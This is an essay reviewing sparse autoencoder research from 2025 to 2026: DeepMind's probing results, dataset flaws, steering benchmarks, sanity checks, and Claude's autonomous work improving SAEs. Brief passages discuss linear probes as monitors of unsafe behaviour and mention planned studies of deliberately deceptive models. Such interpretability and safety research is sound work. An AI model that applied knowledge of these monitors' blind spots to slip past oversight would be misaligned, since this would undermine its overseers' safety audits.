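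The measure was again AUROC, the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data, although after fine-tuning the best one came close to the linear probe in some cases. Probes on several latents did fit the training data. (The post's summary says this took about 20 latents, but its results section says five closed most of the gap.) These probes were nearly perfect on new examples similar to the training data but lost accuracy on the OOD set, whereas the team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

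Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which tests the SAE without restricting the probe to a few latents. On familiar test data, the probe's AUROC was about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations. On OOD data, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one, leaving an AUROC of about 0.95 or 0.96. At that level, the probe would rank four or five pairs in 100 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for a probe on the original activations. The SAE had lost information that mattered much more for unfamiliar prompts than for familiar ones.

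The team were surprised by how well the linear probe did, and expected that such probes could already monitor the most advanced models for unsafe behaviour while using little compute.

### Finding flaws in the data

SAEs helped both teams find mistakes in their datasets. In an early version of the DeepMind test, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe could have relied on the same cue without anyone noticing. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main test, in which the linear probe outperformed the SAEs.

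Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases, including a useful latent in a dataset of human and AI-written text that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels and often seemed to be correct. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases.

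They then found both flaws without an SAE. For the AI-written text, they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences that the probe classified as ungrammatical but the dataset labelled grammatical. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than the probe. Kantamneni and Engels also noted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that using the SAE was much easier in practice, because sites such as Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They thought the probe method might fail when the accidental cue was only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned.

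### What DeepMind stopped doing, and why

Smith and colleagues were unsure what their result implied about SAEs, and wrote that in hindsight they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should win such a test. With enough data, any reasonable probe learns to ignore random noise. It is harder to separate the true signal from a spurious cue that works throughout the training data but fails elsewhere. A probe on a few latents has an advantage only if those latents capture the true signal better than the spurious cue, and an SAE can have as clean a latent for a spurious cue, such as question marks, as for a true signal, such as violence.

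The team also suggested that harmful intent might not reduce to a few concepts, in part because it depends on the judgement of the people who label the prompts. That would make it surprising that the linear probe generalised so well. Another possibility was that the SAE had learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

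The DeepMind researchers deprioritised only "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, and only "for the moment". They planned to keep using SAEs as one tool among several, and were most hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling model behaviour. They advised researchers still working on SAEs to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practical tasks, and gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. Their next projects included comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

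The DeepMind team also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They said their own experiment alone would not have been enough to change their direction. They also relied on three other results: the 113-dataset study, a failed attempt to use SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did poorly at steering. Members of the DeepMind team had worked on the 113-dataset study and the forgetting study, so the agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from unconnected groups. There is little sign that the researchers were looking for negative results, though, and Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

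The same post contains a smaller result about interpretability scores. Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens and are hard to interpret. The usual L0 penalty does little to discourage them, because it counts only the average number of active latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs the same as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. The team added a second term to the penalty, proportional to the square of each latent's firing frequency p:

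penalty = Σ (p + p²/p₀)

With p₀ set to 0.1, for example, the extra term is 2.5 for the single frequent latent and 0.05 for the 50 rare ones together. The change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The team warned that training might just have split each uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones.

This work also exposed a problem with averaging interpretability scores over all latents, as many earlier papers had done. An SAE could have an excellent average score because thousands of its latents each detect one pair of words, even if a few hundred uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. The team recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

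### Was it a fair test of SAEs?

LessWrong's moderators promoted the post to the site's curated list, and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, soon copied an argument about it from the social network X into the comments. Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a different claim from the one about SAEs. Even if an SAE had split the model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few latents might still generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, a negative answer would therefore count against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

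Another reader objected that the SAE may have learned the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. A linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels would naturally match the benchmark better, even if the SAE gave a truer picture of the model. This reader suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human-chosen labels. A commenter on the March follow-up pointed out that some concepts may combine many features, or may not appear as directions at the chosen layer. Unlike an ordinary probe, a probe limited to a few latents cannot combine many weak clues into an answer.

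These objections are sound for probes on a few latents, and the DeepMind team had made part of the case themselves. But the objections do not explain the loss from the reconstruction. If an SAE captured everything, a linear probe could do as well on the reconstruction as on the original activations. The probe that lost 0.039 to 0.048 could use the whole reconstruction, so that loss is evidence of a defect in these SAEs.

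Nanda replied to Marks that the change of direction did not rest on this experiment alone. Several practical tests had failed, and researchers had found a series of faults, including absorption and missing features. The few successes were mostly narrow, or involved discovering something new in a model or dataset. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, Nanda wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Nanda also thought the harmful-intent result mattered in its own right. People want to detect harmful intent, and a method that needed less compute did it better, whether because the SAE was poor or because the model has no such concept.

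This is a sound judgement about what to build, since a company that has labelled examples of harmful prompts should start with a linear probe. It is weaker on whether SAEs reveal how a model works, because several failures on supervised tasks can share the limitation that Marks described.

Marks accepted much of the case but did not blame SAEs for all of the results. In Marks's view, poor reconstruction and muddled latents count against SAEs, but when a simple method outside interpretability matches or beats an SAE, the result mainly shows that the task did not need interpretability. By this standard, a linear probe used only as a classifier falls outside interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it has learned. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, agreed with most of this and said that the experience had lowered their own expectations of interpretability more broadly. Conmy still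 thought that SAEs had delivered too little for the effort the field had put into them.

### Clustering and the Bias in Bios case

Another commenter described SAEs more modestly, comparing them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. In the commenter's view, such methods give a useful first impression but often draw boundaries in odd places, and a supervised method will usually do better once someone knows what to look for. The commenter doubted that SAEs would find the "true representational directions" of a model, and was unsure whether they were better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that use fewer resources and need no access to a model's activations.

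Marks largely agreed. Many people, perhaps most, had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the hope of checking a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents. This hope is close to the final premise of Smith's "strong feature hypothesis", and Marks thought people who had relied on it had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had never expected that much, and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

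In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the results from early 2025, when SAEs performed worse than other methods as classifiers but helped find flaws in the data. However, a simple probe found the same flaws in two datasets, so SAEs should be compared with strong baselines for discovery too.

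Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems, and most of it to overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part that matters. The example came from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper in which Marks and others trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. They used short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, but only those of male professors and female nurses, so nothing in the training data separated gender from profession. Their method, SHIFT, needs no biographies of female professors or male nurses. A person inspects the latents that the classifier depends on and switches off those that seem to concern gender.

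A forum user named Tim weakened this example by showing that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well as SHIFT. Marks accepted the result and declined to argue that SHIFT would still work where deleting words fails. SHIFT may have worked only because switching off those latents amounted to deleting the words, in which case both methods would fail in the same cases. The result doesn't refute the idea of removing a known cue without labelled data, but Bias in Bios no longer shows that an SAE does this better than a much simpler method.

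A reply to Marks questioned whether the problem would arise in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data. This would work for gender and profession, where they could find some male nurses. It is harder in another of Marks's examples, where a model might be trained to give either the answer it believes is correct or the answer its human judge believes is correct. The two answers differ only when the judge is mistaken, and the judge cannot label those cases correctly.

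## The continuing argument, April 2025 to December 2026

Posting about SAEs on LessWrong was already falling when DeepMind published its negative results at the end of the first quarter of 2025. The April 2026 list of tagged posts has one from 2022, 19 from 2023, 105 from 2024, 42 from 2025 and 10 from 2026, the latest from 21 April. The quarterly count peaked at 39 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 24 in the fourth quarter and 18 in the first quarter of 2025, less than half the peak. The next three quarters had 12, 6 and 6 posts.

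These counts measure interest only roughly, since one keen tagger can raise a total and the counts miss posts about SAEs that nobody tagged. Some researchers moved on to related methods such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. A few posts on transcoders carry the SAE tag, but others may not. The counts also treat all posts alike, although four of the ten from 2026 have a single point and one has 100.

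The highest-scoring of the 34 posts from April 2025 onwards (106 points) is about comparing a base model with its chat version. By then, much of the argument about whether SAEs work had moved into papers outside the forum.

### Steering: AxBench and a reply

Golden Gate Claude had made steering the best-known use of SAEs, but it did not show whether a simpler method would have worked as well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so an SAE supposedly had a latent for each one. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and Gemma 2 wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. These responses were the training data for methods that need labelled examples.

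To steer Gemma 2, the researchers added a multiple of a direction to its activations while it answered everyday instructions. For an SAE, this was the latent's decoder direction. For a method called difference in means, it was the average activation on responses with the concept minus the average on responses without it. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

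A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a fluent answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets 0. An answer with 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others gets 3/2.5 = 1.2.

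AxBench also tested detection, using AUROC on passages with and without the concept. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |
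| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Poor descriptions explain much of the SAEs' weakness at detection. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as for counting words. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to name particular tokens and miss broader ideas. But choosing latents that were better detectors did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was wider for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that separates two sets of examples does not necessarily make a model produce the concept.

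In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs had done badly largely because of how people had chosen and labelled the latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the latent fired, counted posts above a threshold as positive, and scored the match with the tag using a version of F1. This score is high only if the latent picks out most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped tags with too few posts, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

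Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. Most of the gap to prompting closed when only the concept score was counted, so the remaining shortfall was mainly in fluency and in following the instruction. In one example, they forced a latent matched to "alcohol" to activate and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then advised drinking responsibly, for an overall score of 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

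The comparison with LoRA probably favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts came from Neuronpedia, and compared it with scores for their own best-matched tags. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

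The reply only partly supports the hope that SAEs would make labels unnecessary. The SAE learned its directions without labels, and some of them steer well, but finding those directions took labelled text, which could also be used to compute a difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the tags that the SAE's latents matched best, and someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't select concepts this way. In AxBench, where the concepts were chosen first, labelled examples did not help to find better steering latents.

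Researchers may be able to pick good latents without labelled text. A note in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes as preliminary.

### Trained latents against random ones

A latent can be useful for steering without matching anything the model uses as a unit. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test for such a match, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had in 2022, but on a harder problem. Their data had 32 features per dimension, compared with two in the 2022 data, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

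When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Yet the BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction captured about 67% of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. The team then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four captured about 71% of the variance.

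TopK's success in the simpler case shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The other designs reconstructed the data well in a different way. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every example leaves less room for such alternatives. The features in their experiment occur independently, unlike those of real language, so the percentages may not carry over to a language model. But as in the 2022 experiment, good reconstruction did not prove that the dictionary was right.

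Nobody can count recovered features in a real model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were partly random. In one version they fixed the decoder at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, which they called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

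The headline results look bad for SAEs. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on classifying texts with a single latent. On a test of whether changing latents can edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The partly random versions captured 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs.

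However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always almost perpendicular. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a real feature perpendicular to it, both of length one, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Each latent can therefore turn a long way towards a real feature, and its encoder can learn without restriction. With a fully fixed encoder or decoder, the captured variance fell to about 60%, and the fact-editing score was mostly about 0.6.

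The single-latent classification result is harder to dismiss. It depends on the encoder, so the fairest comparison is with the version that has a fixed random encoder. That version scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Among more than 70,000 random latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who reports that an SAE "has a latent for" some concept should check how well the best of 70,000 random latents would do. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method, and offer the random versions as a minimum test for new designs.

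### Known and unknown concepts

DeepMind's interpretability team had also stopped trusting reconstruction as a guide. By December 2025 they were no longer mainly trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They thought they would have progressed faster in 2024 if they had measured SAEs by practical tasks instead. They still rated SAEs highly for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but they believed that someone who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset for it.

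Peng and colleagues used the same division, between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, to explain the evidence as a whole. They explained the poor probing results partly by noting that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and the poor steering results by noting that models are trained to follow instructions. Neither prompting nor a probe produces a list of candidate concepts the way a sparse autoencoder does.

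The position paper's main example is a method for finding what makes a news headline popular. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text, and select the latents that best predict how many people engage with a headline. A language model then describes each selected latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about surprise attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic modelling or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The early 2025 debate lacked this kind of comparison with other discovery methods, although Rajiv Movva, who led the headline work, is also a lead author of the position paper.

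Another example comes from Anthropic's work on how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. Experiments that changed these features confirmed that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance. It would have been hard to guess this mechanism and train a probe for it. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, the method was a close relative of SAEs rather than a standard SAE.

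Other researchers have used SAEs to compare the outputs of different models. Nanda co-wrote one of these studies after DeepMind's change of direction. Movva and others examined the human preference data that companies use to train chat models. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability.

Discovery also tolerates faulty latents better than classification does. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to hypothesize that headlines about surprise do well, but it misses a third of such headlines. The researcher can still test the hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without using the latent again. Absorption, which would ruin a detector, might therefore not prevent this use.

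This check catches wrong suggestions, but it can't find concepts for which the SAE has no latent. If SAEs mostly learn common features, as they did on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, searches using them will tend to miss rare ones. Such omissions matter little to someone who wants a few good ideas about headlines, but they are a serious problem in a safety audit, where the worrying behavior may be rare and an empty result could wrongly reassure people.

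Anthropic has continued to use SAEs alongside newer methods. The June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a variant, turn-averaged SAEs. Anthropic has also developed natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

### Letting Claude improve SAEs

The most popular tagged post of 2026 is *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, published in March by Chanin, who had led the work on absorption. Chanin gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a synthetic benchmark and told it to raise the score. The benchmark has about 16,000 known features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and the SAEs had 4,096 latents. The best earlier design, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a logistic regression probe.

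Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional hints. The idea that most impressed Chanin came from a 2010 paper that Claude found by itself. An ordinary SAE encodes an activation once. Claude's version encodes the activation, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from it, and runs the remainder through the encoder again. It then adds 0.3 times the result to the first latent values and selects the active latents again. This can recover a latent that the first pass missed, because the part of the activation it should have explained is still in the remainder.

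The SAE's directions improved less than its ability to detect features. Their average similarity to the true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, and Chanin estimated that 4,096 latents could reach only about 0.87 even with a perfect encoder. A latent can therefore fire at nearly the right times and still have a somewhat inaccurate direction, which would matter for steering.

It is uncertain whether any of this helps with language models. The second encoding step, at the strength that worked best on the benchmark, seemed to break SAEs trained on a real model. Chanin found the SAEBench scores too noisy to settle the matter, and estimated that testing one change properly would cost more than $1,000. A commenter warned that an AI system can try so many ideas that some will raise a score by luck, especially without separate data for the final test. Chanin agreed that this had probably happened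 to some extent. Bussmann, who had worked on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, had run the same experiment two weeks earlier. The Claude agents in his experiment found a different solution, with an F1 of 0.989.

These results show that progress on SAEs is easy where there is a fast test with known answers. No one has yet built such a test that also predicts how well an SAE performs on a real model.

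### Was the retreat justified?

One of AxBench's authors has argued that researchers converged on SAEs in 2024 without a record of practical successes, when they should have spread their efforts over several methods. In this author's view, the field then paid little attention to negative results until prominent SAE researchers voiced doubts, after which many researchers gave up on SAEs, and some on interpretability as a whole, faster than the evidence warranted.

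The tag list supports the first half of this account better than the second. The number of posts rose from 19 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, before the large practical tests of early 2025. But the number began falling in late 2024 and declined fairly steadily, with no sudden drop after the DeepMind post. Opinion may have changed more abruptly than posting did, because a project can take months to be posted.

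In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso calls the retreat an overcorrection. He has worked on SAEs with Chanin, but says SAEs did not help in his own interpretability research. He accepts that they make large errors, explaining only about 80% of the variance in activations, and that many latents are uninterpretable. He argues that SAEs are still usable because researchers tracing how a model produces an answer can include the SAE's error as a separate component. If that component matters, they know the latents have missed something relevant.

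Garriga-Alonso also reads some of the negative evidence differently. SAEs scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones, which he attributes mainly to the automated interpretability scoring. He expects the scoring to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. To improve SAEs, he suggests using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or replacing the assumption that features are directions.

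His case depends on a goal that DeepMind's team no longer puts first, which is to understand fully how a model works. He thinks the only way to do this is to find the model's concepts, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Given that goal, the fact that SAEs do worse than probes at classification is no reason to stop, because a probe finds only the concept its labels specify. Having no better alternative is a reason to keep looking for a decomposition, but it is weaker support for SAEs in particular, since several of his proposals would replace their basic assumptions.
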